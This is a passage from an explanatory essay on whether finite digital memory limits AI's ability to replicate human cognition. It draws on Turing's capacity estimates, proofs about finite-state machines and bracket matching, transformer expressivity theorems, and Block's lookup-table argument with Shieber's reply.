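# Does finite digital memory limit what AI can replicate of human cognition?

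## The argument and the terms it uses

Digital computers store information as bits, each of which is either 0 or 1, and any actual machine has a finite number of them. The human brain stores information differently, largely in the strengths of the connections between its nerve cells, and nobody has directly measured how much it holds. Some people conclude from this contrast that artificial intelligence (AI) can never replicate everything human minds do, and that an AI that began improving itself would soon run out of storage. In this debate, human cognition means everything that minds do, including perception, memory, language, reasoning and planning.

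Written out, the argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Digital memory is finite.
2. The capacity of the human brain is unknown, and may be larger than that of any computer or of a different kind altogether.
3. Therefore AI cannot replicate all of human cognition.
4. Therefore AI systems that improve AI systems must stop improving early.

Line 1 is true but weaker than it sounds, because a finite memory need not be fixed in size. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing granted that most actual computers have only a finite store, but said that one can imagine engineers adding more and more as required.

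The first problem is the step to line 3, because "may be larger" does not support "cannot". For the conclusion to follow, the brain must actually be larger, or of another kind, and cognition must depend on the difference. Line 4 also assumes that improving an AI system takes the whole range of human abilities, which is hardly obvious. Turing's list of things that people said machines would never do includes enjoying strawberries and cream, and a machine that could not enjoy them might still design a better machine. Line 4 could therefore be false even if line 3 were true. If self-improvement ran into some other obstacle, line 4 could also be true without line 3.

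The argument contains three claims that need different evidence. The quantity claim is that the brain holds more bits than computers can, which is a question of measurement. The kind claim is that the brain is continuous and computers are not, which is a question for mathematics and physics. The growth claim is that memory limits prevent a rapid intelligence explosion. Whether this is true depends on how fast AI systems could improve one another and what hardware they would need.

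### Quantity: bits, states and Turing's estimate

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, and eight bits make a byte. A state is the complete condition of a system at one moment. One bit allows two states, two bits allow four, and a memory of N bits has 2^N possible states. Each extra bit doubles the count, so even a modest number of bits allows an enormous number of states.

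Turing estimated that the computer then running at Manchester had about 2^165,000 states, or roughly 10^50,000. He took the base-two logarithm of that number as the machine's storage capacity, which gives 165,000 bits, or about 20 kilobytes. The logarithm is convenient because the capacities of two machines add when the machines are joined, whereas their numbers of states multiply.

Critics told Turing that a machine could never have as much diversity of behaviour as a man. He answered that this was just a way of saying that a machine could not have much storage capacity, and noted that until fairly recently a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare. The criticism was a fair description of the machines people had seen, but it gave no reason to expect that later ones would have as little memory.

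Turing reported that estimates of the brain's storage capacity ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits (1.25 gigabytes to 125 terabytes), but he did not say how they were made. He leaned toward the lower values and believed that only a very small fraction of the capacity was used for the higher types of thinking. He thought most of the rest probably held visual impressions.

Turing's guess about how much storage a machine would need was lower still. He had proposed a test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He wrote that he would be surprised if playing it satisfactorily took more than about 10^9 bits (125 megabytes), at any rate against a blind man. That is half the 2 × 10^9 bits he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He also predicted that in about fifty years a computer with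 about 10^9 bits of storage would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

Turing presented these as conjectures, and later writers have not always quoted them correctly. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) cites Turing as estimating that 10^7 bits would be enough to pass the test, but he wrote that a store of that size was practicable with the techniques of 1950.

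A range of five orders of magnitude is wide enough that it would be fair to call the brain's capacity unknown, but that uncertainty is not evidence that the capacity is large. Evidence for a large capacity would be an observation that is more likely if the capacity is large than if it is small, and we would expect to lack a good measurement in either case. One reason for the uncertainty is that neuroscientists do not know precisely how synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, encode information. Trazzi and Yampolskiy note that some synapses can encode several bits by transmitting at different strengths, which would raise an estimate based on one bit per synapse. They also note that individual synapses are not completely independent of one another, which would lower it. The brain's capacity can also have an upper bound even if our estimates of it are very uncertain.

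Two kinds of estimate could narrow the range. Structural capacity is the most information the brain's physical parts could hold, estimated from anatomy. Functional capacity is the information people demonstrably learn and can use, estimated from behaviour. The two can differ because part of the brain's structure may store nothing that shows up in what people can do. The quantity claim is therefore much harder to defend if functional capacity is the one that matters.

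Even the top of Turing's range, 10^15 bits, would be attainable. Trazzi and Yampolskiy put the cost of that much hard-drive storage at no more than about $50,000 at 2017 prices. A defender of the quantity claim therefore has to argue for a figure well above 10^15, or for a task that needs far more storage than the brain has. Mind Matters (2019), an outlet that publishes commentary on natural and artificial intelligence, made the second kind of argument, suggesting that a record of all of a person's actions over a lifetime could exceed the available storage. It conceded in the same article that such a record would be a poor sort of intelligence, because intelligence compresses. A short program for multiplication can replace an endless table of products, so the size of a record of behaviour is a poor guide to the memory needed to produce the behaviour. Knight (2025), in *Why the Brain Cannot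 Be a Digital Computer*, uses a bit count for a different purpose, to argue that a lifetime of conscious experience needs more bits than the brain itself can store.

### Kind: finite, countable and uncountable

The kind claim also uses the term "finite-state machine", which means a machine with a fixed number of states and no further storage. Its whole behaviour fits in a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input. Turing's example is a wheel that clicks round 120 degrees once a second, with a lever that can stop it and a lamp that lights in one position. The wheel has three states, so its storage capacity is about 1.6 bits.

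A Turing machine is a finite-state machine that can also read and write on an unlimited tape. At each step it reads the symbol on one square of the tape, and a finite table determines which symbol it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters. Colin Causey, of the University of Findlay, gives the usual view that modern computers are equivalent to Turing machines if one ignores their finite memory. Because that memory is finite, every computer ever built is strictly a finite-state machine, with a table too large for anyone to write out.

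The argument about memory often goes wrong by confusing "finite" with "countable". A set is countable if one could list its members one by one, even if the list never ends. A one-gigabyte memory contains 8 billion bits, so it has 2 to the power 8 billion possible states, a finite number with about 2.4 billion decimal digits. The set of all possible Turing machine programs is countably infinite. It is infinite because there is always a longer program, and it is countable because each program is a finite string of symbols. One can list the strings of length one, then those of length two, and so on, and every program will appear somewhere in the list.

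The real numbers, which include every point on a continuous line, are uncountable. Given any list of numbers between 0 and 1, each written as an endless decimal, we can construct a number whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first entry, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second entry, and so on (using only digits such as 4 and 5, to avoid decimals like 0.4999... that can be written in two ways). The new number is also between 0 and 1 but differs from every entry, so no such list can be complete.

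*Simulating Cognition with Quantum Computers* (2019) uses this distinction to argue that classical computation is inadequate for cognition, because a classical computer works with discrete symbols and presupposes countable sets, while the continuum is uncountable. Actual computers are even more limited, since they have only finitely many states. But the objection also makes line 1 of the argument irrelevant, because adding memory cannot give a machine a continuum. Even an endless tape would only make it a true Turing machine. If cognition depended on uncountably many distinct brain states, a computer with infinite memory would fail too. If it does not, the kind claim fails and the dispute is again about quantities.

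*Turing Machines Cannot Simulate the Human Mind* (Muraleedharan, 2022) is about machines with an infinite tape. It asks whether a program could correctly answer the question "Is your memory infinite?" If a program running on a Turing machine answers "yes" after a finite time, it has used only a finite amount of tape. On a machine whose tape is finite but longer than that amount, the same program would go through the same steps and answer "yes" again, this time wrongly. A program that tried to inspect the whole tape of a Turing machine would never finish. Human mathematicians know that a Turing machine has infinite memory, so Muraleedharan concludes that they can do something the machine cannot.

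The conclusion does not follow, because mathematicians know that the tape is infinite only by having defined it that way, and a program given the same definition as a premise could print the same answer. A person who could only type questions to an unfamiliar machine and wait a finite time for replies would be in no better position than the program. Turing had already responded to the general form of this argument. He wrote that mathematicians had proved that any given machine must answer some questions wrongly or not at all, but that people had only stated, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits.

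There are reasons to think that human cognition has finite limits too. Turing modelled computation on a human clerk in 1936, and *Hypercomputation* (2012) quotes his argument that the clerk has finitely many states of mind because, if there were infinitely many, some would be "arbitrarily close" and the clerk would confuse them. *Classical Computer, Quantum Computer, and the Gödel's theorem* (2021) argues similarly that mathematicians use a finite number of symbols and rules and carry out finitely many steps, and concludes that finite resources limit any thinking machine, including the human brain. In *Toward the quantification of cognition* (2020), Granger treats any such system, including the brain, as a finite-state machine plus a set of permitted memory operations. He argues from human abilities and brain anatomy that human cognition belongs to a class of machines markedly less powerful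 than Turing machines. His claim is contested, but it counts against the claim that human cognition differs in kind from what finite machines do.

None of this proves that a computer can do everything a mind does. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, describes a more modest position, that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove some part of cognition to be beyond computation, and that no such argument has won the general acceptance mathematicians give to, say, Turing's proof that no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop.

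### What it would mean to replicate cognition

Line 3 is the claim that AI cannot "replicate" cognition, and the word has two meanings that set very different standards. Emulation means reproducing a brain's internal processes closely enough that its behaviour follows from them. A behavioural match means doing what people can do, by whatever internal process. The ambiguity was already present in the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name. Rapaport points out that the proposal begins with a machine that can simulate every feature of intelligence but ends by asking only for one whose behaviour people would call intelligent in a human.

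Continuity is a much bigger problem for emulation than for a behavioural match. Turing accepted that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, and that a small error in the size of an impulse reaching a nerve cell may make a large difference to the outgoing impulse. He denied that an interrogator could exploit this. His example was the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print when asked for the value of π, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and the interrogator would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

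Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) distinguishes the same two standards. Computer memories can be copied reliably, but Aaronson, a computer scientist, thinks it quite possible that nobody can measure and copy brain states without disturbing them. That might rule out an exact duplicate of a particular person. Yet he suggests no barrier to a digital computer passing the Turing test, and he allows that a digital "mockup" of a person might fool their closest friends and relatives, possibly for decades.

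The philosopher John Searle separates three questions: whether the brain is a digital computer, whether the mind is a computer program, and whether a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations. He firmly answers no to the second, because he thinks the formal rules of a program do not guarantee any mental content. Accepting that answer, and also denying that the brain is a digital computer, would still leave the third question open, since meteorologists simulate the atmosphere every day and it is not a digital computer either.

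### Growth: the intelligence explosion, and storage against speed

The growth claim concerns the "intelligence explosion", an idea that the mathematician Irving John Good introduced in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would be left far behind. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the passage. "Intelligence explosion" now means rapidly accelerating growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems.

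Good's definition requires a machine to excel at all intellectual activities, but the explosion he describes depends on only one of them, designing machines. An AI that was excellent at AI research and poor at much else could start the explosion without meeting his definition, so a gap in an AI's replication of human cognition does not by itself prevent it.

Finite memory might still impose a ceiling, a level that a growing capability cannot pass. The word "early" in line 4 assumes that this ceiling is low, but it could be high. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) treats explosive growth as possible over a long range below an upper limit. Anyone defending the growth claim has to say roughly where the ceiling is and how quickly AI systems would approach it.

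Storage capacity is also different from the speed at which a machine can read what it stores. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that a processor can read from its memory each second. If a machine held 125 terabytes, the top of Turing's range, and had to read all of them once for each answer, then at one terabyte per second every answer would take a little over two minutes. The machine would have enough storage but be too slow for conversation. Turing argued that a digital computer can mimic any discrete-state machine if it has adequate storage and works fast enough. He did not expect speed to be the obstacle, since parts of the machines of 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Whether or not he was right, a shortage of bandwidth would slow self-improvement without limiting how far it could go, so evidence of such a shortage does not show that self-improvement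 has a limit.

Some researchers who worry about self-improving AI see memory limits as something people would have to impose. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recommend restricting the storage of an artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities across the whole human range, so that it could not keep a permanent offline copy of Wikipedia. They recommend this because they see no built-in limit on memory or computing power that would hold such a system to the human level.

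## What mathematics proves about machines with finite memory

Some tasks are provably impossible for any finite-state machine, meaning a machine with a fixed, finite memory. A simple example is checking whether brackets match. In the string (()()) every opening bracket has a closing partner, while (() has one opening bracket too many. The depth of a string is the largest number of brackets open at once, so (()()) has depth two. No finite-state machine can check strings of every depth correctly, however large its memory.

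### An eight-state machine and nested brackets

Suppose an engineer builds a machine with eight states, which is three bits of memory. It reads a string one bracket at a time and ends in a state that means either "matched" or "not matched". We can prove in four steps that it will make a mistake:

1. Feed the machine nine different strings: no opening brackets at all, then one, two, and so on up to eight.
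2. There are nine strings and only eight states, so at least two of the strings leave the machine in the same state. (This is the pigeonhole principle: if nine pigeons occupy eight holes, some hole has at least two pigeons.) Suppose these are the strings of three and seven brackets.
3. Add three closing brackets to both strings. The machine continues from the same state and reads the same symbols, so it ends in the same state both times.
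4. The string ((())) is matched, but the other string still has four open brackets. The machine gives the same verdict on both, so one verdict is wrong.

The argument works for any pair of strings and any number of states, so a machine with N states will make a mistake on some string of depth N or less.

The best eight-state machine for checking whether brackets balance uses seven states to count from zero to six open brackets, and one to mark strings that are already invalid, such as those that start with a closing bracket. It is correct up to a nesting depth of six and fails at depth seven. But 30 bits of memory are enough for a depth of about a billion.

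The task is much harder with two kinds of bracket. The string ([)] is wrong even though the counts are right, so the machine's state has to record which kind is open at each level. There are 2^d possible sequences of d open brackets. A machine with eight states can now handle only depth two, and each further level requires another bit of memory. One gigabyte would be enough for a depth of about 8 billion.

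People without paper fail much sooner. Clauses can be nested like brackets, as in "The report the committee the minister appointed wrote vanished." Many readers need a second look to see that the minister appointed the committee, the committee wrote the report, and the report vanished. With one more level it becomes "The report the committee the minister the voters disliked appointed wrote vanished", and most readers lose track. The words are ordinary and the grammar only repeats one rule, so the difficulty is in remembering the unfinished clauses. Similarly, few people could listen to twenty round and square opening brackets in random order and then close them all correctly from memory, though a machine with 21 bits could.

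The limit is real, but it does not distinguish people from computers, and it never matters over a human lifetime. Someone who heard one bracket every second for eighty years, without sleeping, would hear about 2.5 billion of them, and roughly 320 megabytes would be enough to match them all, even if there were two kinds of bracket. Anyone claiming that the proof applies to computers but not to brains would have to show that a brain has infinitely many usable states. The proof need not apply to a network whose connection weights were exact real numbers, but whether anything physical can store such a number is a question for physics.

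### Turing's clerk

People can use pencil and paper to check whether brackets match, however deeply they are nested. Turing's analysis of a human clerk in *On Computable Numbers* (1936) explains why. The clerk works on paper divided into squares, each holding one symbol from a finite alphabet, and can see only a limited number of squares at once. His next step depends on the symbols he sees and on which of his finitely many states of mind he is in. In one step, he can change a symbol, look at a nearby square and enter a new state of mind.

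According to Rapaport, Turing first investigated how humans compute and then showed that a machine could do it in the same way. A Turing machine replaces the human clerk with a finite table of rules and the clerk's paper with a tape.

In this analysis the clerk's unlimited memory comes entirely from the paper. Turing pointed out that the clerk can avoid more complicated states of mind by writing down more symbols. The clerk could even stop after every step, forget everything and resume later, as long as he left himself a note on how to continue.

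With enough paper, the clerk needs only five states to do the bracket task at every depth, which even a billion states could not do without paper. He moves right until he finds a closing bracket, crosses it out, then moves left to the nearest opening bracket not yet crossed out and crosses that out too. He repeats this until no closing brackets remain. The string is not matched if a closing bracket has no partner or an opening bracket is left over. Three of the states are for looking for a closing bracket, looking for an opening bracket, and checking for leftovers, and the other two are for the verdicts.

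The same reasoning applies to a computer with added storage. The processor corresponds to the clerk and the disks correspond to the paper. If an operator adds another disk whenever the computer runs out of space, the computer and its disks can compute whatever the clerk can. However, computers normally find data by numerical address, and a 64-bit address can distinguish only 2^64 bytes, or about 18 billion gigabytes. The computer can get around this limit by requesting "the next disk" or "the previous disk", just as a Turing machine moves along its tape one square at a time without numbering the squares.

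It is fair to compare a person without paper to a computer with fixed memory, or a person with paper to a computer with expandable storage. The argument from finite memory looks strong only if it compares a computer with fixed memory to a person with unlimited paper. The fair comparisons hold even though people keep learning. Their states of mind multiply over the years but remain finite in number over a finite life, and engineers can add memory to a computer over the years too.

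### Functions that no program computes

Another argument starts from the difference between countable and uncountable sets. Consider functions that assign a whole number to every whole number, such as doubling or squaring. The programs that might compute them are countable, but the functions themselves are not. The proof follows the one for the real numbers. Given any list of such functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, define a new function g by

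g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1.

Then g differs from each function fₙ at the number n, so it is not on the list. Each program computes at most one such function, so programs compute only a countable subset of an uncountable set, and in that sense almost all of these functions have no program.

The theorem is correct, but like the argument from the continuum, it does not depend on memory being finite, since it holds even for machines with an endless tape. It is also not about people, so concluding that people can do something computers cannot requires a further premise, that people compute at least one of the functions no computer can.

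There is little reason to believe that premise. Any method that one person can explain to another has a finite description in words, symbols and diagrams, and finite descriptions are countable too. So almost all functions also lack any method that a person could state. People also don't seem to do better than programs at determining whether a given program will ever stop, which Turing proved no program can do in general. Mathematicians have settled the question for many particular programs, but nobody has produced a method that works for every program.

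People have abilities that they cannot put into words, such as recognising a face, but these do not establish the premise. An ability we cannot describe may still be computable, and programs do recognise faces. A record of someone's behaviour could not establish the premise either. A person gives finitely many answers in a lifetime, and for any finite list of answers, some program produces the same ones, if only by storing them in a table.

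Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that human-level AI is impossible because the brain is a complex system and no known type of mathematical model can predict such a system accurately. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, found a similar gap in this argument. He replied that it would show at most that human-level AI is impossible in practice with current techniques. Showing that it is logically impossible would require a proof that no other type of model could work, which Landgrebe and Smith do not give. Rapaport also questioned whether AI needs a perfect model, since people vary in ability and a machine would only have to get within the human range.

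### Endlessly many sentences

People can understand sentences they have never encountered, and there seems to be no longest sentence. Linguists call this ability productivity. It can look like evidence that human capacity is unlimited, because nobody could store endlessly many sentences individually.

But a finite rule can produce infinitely many sentences. For example, a rule might start with "it is raining" and allow "Ann thinks that" or "Ben doubts that" to be added in front of any sentence already formed. This gives 2^k sentences with k added phrases. A machine can recognise the whole infinite set with very little memory, because it can return to the same state after each complete phrase. The nested sentences about the minister's committee are different, because a reader has to remember each noun until its verb arrives.

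Nobody has understood a sentence with a million clauses. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is a speaker's knowledge of the rules of a language, from performance, which is what the speaker does with limited memory, attention and time. The rules of English allow a sentence with fifty levels of nesting, but no listener could follow it. The productivity argument is therefore about competence.

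We can make the same distinction for a computer. A short bracket-checking program can be correct for every depth of nesting, although any machine running it will run out of memory at some depth. People and computers can both handle endlessly many sentences if we ignore memory limits, and neither can if we take those limits into account. The argument therefore depends on judging people by their competence and computers by their performance.

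The comparison is harder for neural networks, because nobody writes the rule into them. A network may learn a procedure that works on strings like those in its training data but fails on longer ones. We therefore need to know which rules a network could follow in principle.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Current language models use a type of neural network called the transformer. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. These numbers go through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information from different positions in the text. The final layer produces the next token. One trip through the layers is called a pass. The number of layers is fixed, so a pass has the same number of successive stages of computation for a long input as for a short one.

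What theorists can prove depends heavily on precision, the number of bits the network uses for each number. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) defines fixed precision to mean that every parameter and intermediate value comes from one finite set of numbers, much like the number formats in real hardware. Other theorists let the precision grow with the logarithm of the input length, which gives each number roughly enough bits to number the positions in the text.

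The type of attention also matters. Real models use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over positions. Many proofs use hard attention, which takes information only from the highest-scoring position or positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the main results:

| Written intermediate steps | Precision | Attention | What the model can compute |
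|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed | Softmax or averaging hard | Only problems in AC⁰ |
| None | About log n bits | Softmax or averaging hard | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Fixed | Softmax | Only problems in AC⁰ |
| About log n | About log n bits | Softmax | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Up to a fixed power of n | About log n bits | Averaging hard | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
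| Unlimited | About log n bits | Softmax | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

AC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n. TC⁰ also allows gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. Both classes lie within polynomial time, the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is much smaller than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

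In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) worked out exactly what a transformer can recognise in one pass if it has fixed precision, softmax attention, attention only to earlier positions, and no encoding of position. Such a transformer can recognise a set of strings only if some finite-state machine can do so without ever returning to a state it has left. This rules out even checking that brackets match when none are nested. To check ()(), a machine has to alternate between "nothing open" and "one open". A three-state machine can do this for strings of any length, but such a transformer cannot. The obstacle is the way the network computes, so more memory for parameters would not remove it.

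Li and Cotterell tested the theorem by training small transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and testing them on strings of 41 to 500, using five random seeds and three learning rates. On each of the five sets of strings that transformers should be able to recognise according to the theorem, at least one run scored 100 per cent. On brackets of depth one, the best run scored 87.7 per cent. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory, scored 100 per cent on the same task, so the task could be learned from the data.

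The exact boundary does not apply to commercial language models, which do encode position. It also shifts when other assumptions change. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* shows that, at the same fixed precision, restricting attention to the most recent positions changes which strings a transformer can recognise. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, proved that a softmax transformer with rounded numbers can simulate any finite-state machine in one pass, on inputs up to a maximum length, if the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of that length.

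### What written steps and external memory add

A language model can also write intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of its input for the next pass, so the text serves the same purpose as the clerk's paper. The table shows that a few steps add little computational power and that unlimited steps are enough to simulate any Turing machine.

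As Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, the transformer has no room for the tape itself, so at each step it writes down the simulated machine's new state, the symbol the machine writes, and the direction it moves. To find the symbol on the current square, the transformer adds up the past movements to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what the machine wrote.

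The early proofs required the network's precision or size to grow with the input. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that both can stay fixed if the context window grows. A transformer with a window of s tokens can solve the same problems as a Turing machine with s squares of tape, up to a constant factor in s. The window only has to match the memory a task needs, which can be far less than the number of steps the task takes.

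Li and Wang's construction uses the window as a queue. Each new token pushes out the oldest one, and each token records a tape symbol and a machine state. The transformer takes the symbol from the oldest token and the state from the newest, looks up the matching rule and writes the result as the next token, so the tape's contents cycle through the window. One layer with one attention unit is enough, but a computation of t steps on s squares can take about t × s tokens. The proof assumes hard attention, unlimited written steps, a window at least as long as the input, and a position encoding that is adjusted by a fixed formula each time the window gets longer.

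That last assumption explains an apparent contradiction with *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026), which argues that no fixed-precision transformer is Turing complete, meaning able to simulate every Turing machine. One reason is that a common method of encoding position starts to repeat on long inputs when the numbers are rounded. Li and Wang avoid this problem by changing the encoding to suit the window. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what may change while the model still counts as the same model.

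A model whose window has a fixed length is still a finite-state machine. If it always chooses its top-scoring next token, its behaviour depends only on the text in the window. With 100,000 possible tokens and a window of one million tokens, there are about 10^5,000,000 possible full windows, so specifying one takes about 16.6 million bits, or 2 megabytes. The parameters do not add to this figure because they do not change while the model runs. The bracket proof therefore applies, and with two kinds of bracket such a model would fail by the time the brackets are nested about 17 million deep.

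External storage removes this limit, as paper does for the clerk. A model that can save a symbol, move to a neighbouring location and read what is there only has to look up a rule for the current state and symbol at each step. Each lookup is a short input of fixed length, so the problems with precision and long inputs do not arise. The model also does not have to write out every step. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes constant-size transformers that can do part of this work in repeated internal passes instead of in written tokens.

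Brösamle and Eckstein made the assumptions more realistic by using softmax attention and rounding. Their transformers can simulate any Turing machine up to a chosen time limit, with depth and width that grow only with the logarithm of that limit. If the model periodically writes a summary and continues from it alone, the model's size depends on the memory the task needs, not on the running time. They argue that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough in their constructions for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens.

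Brösamle and Eckstein also trained small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure for Sudoku puzzles. Six-layer models that kept all their working in the window did badly on puzzles that needed up to 16,384 tokens. Increasing the depth to eight layers fixed this, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. A 12-layer model that wrote summaries did much better still. Trained only on puzzles that needed at most 4,096 tokens of working, it solved 99.96 per cent of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, which each took between one million and nine million tokens, because a harder Sudoku needs a longer search but no more memory at any one time. However, the researchers had supplied the search procedure, and they caution that training may not find a computation even if a transformer has been proved able to represent it.

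## Lookup tables and a disputed proof about learning human behaviour

A machine with enough memory could hold a conversation just by looking up every reply in a stored list. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to show that sensible conversation does not prove intelligence. But the list would be far too long for any real machine to store, so a real machine that converses well must produce its replies some other way.

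### Block's machine

A typist can type only a limited number of sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagined a very large team of programmers listing every such conversation in which one side always makes sense. To keep that side consistent, they might write what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

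When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that conversation. After the interrogator's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It repeats this until the hour is up.

The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, the credit would belong to the programmer who thought of it. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies as well as on which replies it can produce.

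The machine works only for conversations up to a fixed length, but Block pointed out that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years.

### The size of the table

Suppose a conversation consists of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible conversations is

50,000^200 ≈ 10^940.

Any one of them takes only about 390 bytes to write down, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

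Most of these conversations are gibberish, so a table that leaves those out could be smaller. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber uses Claude Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit per character, or five bits per word, because much of each word is predictable from what came before. Two hundred tokens are roughly 150 words, which gives about 2^750, or 10^226, plausible conversations. The machine also needs only one reply for each thing the interrogator might have typed so far, so if the interrogator types half the words, about 10^113 entries are enough. That is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, for a conversation that would take less than a minute to speak.

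Block knew that the table was impossibly large. He roughly estimated that an hour-long test would require 10^1500 conversations. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is. He also suggested ways to save memory, such as restricting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, which would still leave about 10^586 sequences of 200 words. Block accepted that such methods only postpone the explosion in the table's size, since "the whole point of the machine is to substitute memory for intelligence".

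### What passing a test shows about a real machine

Shieber granted that Block's machine is logically possible, but asked what we could conclude about a physical machine that passed the test. He first generalized from the conversations a judge holds to the ones the judge might have held, then compared the number of possible conversations with the machine's memory.

The first step is necessary because storing replies to the questions a judge asks takes very little memory. A thousand one-minute conversations fit into little more than a megabyte. The judge therefore has to choose questions at random, so that the machine's builders cannot predict them. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, red probably covers more than half the board.

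Suppose a machine can handle no more than half of all possible conversations. Shieber shows that its chance of doing well in more than three quarters of k randomly chosen conversations is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A machine that does well in that many random tests can therefore almost certainly handle most untested conversations.

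The second step is to count those conversations. Covering only half of them halves the table, but this hardly helps, because making the conversation one character longer doubles the table again. Shieber therefore asked how long a conversation a table filling the whole universe could cover. He deliberately overestimated the universe's storage at 10^200 bits, and found that even this would hold a table for less than a minute of conversation.

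Shieber's later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), takes into account the time needed to consult such a large memory. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so distant parts of the memory are useless in a short conversation. Shieber calculated that this reduces the limit from about 37 seconds to about 27 and makes it independent of the size of the universe.

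The table below shows how little adding memory gains. The figures are based on one bit per stored reply, five bits per word of English and a speaking rate of 200 words a minute. They include signal travel time only in the mile-wide case.

| Memory available | Words the table could cover | Speaking time |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 bits, the top of Turing's range for the brain | 10 | 3 seconds |
| A sphere with a radius of one mile, at a terabit per cubic centimetre | 19 | 6 seconds |
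| 10^120 bits, a more careful estimate for the universe | 80 | 24 seconds |
| 10^200 bits, Shieber's deliberate overestimate | 140 | 40 seconds |
| 10^1200 bits | 800 | 4 minutes |

A machine of feasible size that passes a long test with unpredictable questions must therefore generalise, meaning that it responds well to questions for which nobody has stored a reply. This argument depends on memory being finite, because with unlimited memory a judge could never rule out that the machine was looking everything up. Limited memory therefore makes a good conversation evidence that machines can think, even though the limit was supposed to show that they cannot.

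The judge has to raise topics that the builders did not prepare for. Otherwise a small table may be enough, and people who read the transcript afterwards cannot tell that the builders had prepared for the topics. The machine must also have no outside help. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes part in two tests at once and passes each judge's messages to the other. The program needs almost no memory, yet both judges have a sensible conversation because they are talking to each other.

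### What the argument leaves open about understanding

A program can generalise by very shallow means. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, about two hundred lines long, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If someone mentioned their father, it might answer "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" That one rule handles endlessly many sentences that nobody has stored. People who set out to test the program's abilities soon saw through it, but Block suggested that a moderate number of stored conversations combined with a set of such tricks might do as well as most people. Shieber's calculation does not exclude this hybrid, because the hybrid is not a pure table. The calculation shows that a successful machine must process what the interrogator types, but not that the processing must resemble human thought.

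Block also imagined a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the movements of every particle in their body. Its memory would not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so a counting argument cannot rule it out. Block thought this computer was arguably unintelligent too, and said the same of one that simulates the person's nerve cells. Shieber reports that Block later said a related claim, about a robot that works from a description of a person's psychology, went too far.

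Shieber claimed only to have defeated Block's argument against the Turing test, and left open whether another argument might succeed. Someone who agrees with Searle that a program's rules do not guarantee mental content can accept all of Shieber's calculations and still deny that the machine understands anything. But that objection does not depend on memory being finite, since it would apply equally to a machine with infinite memory.

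### The AI-by-learning theorem

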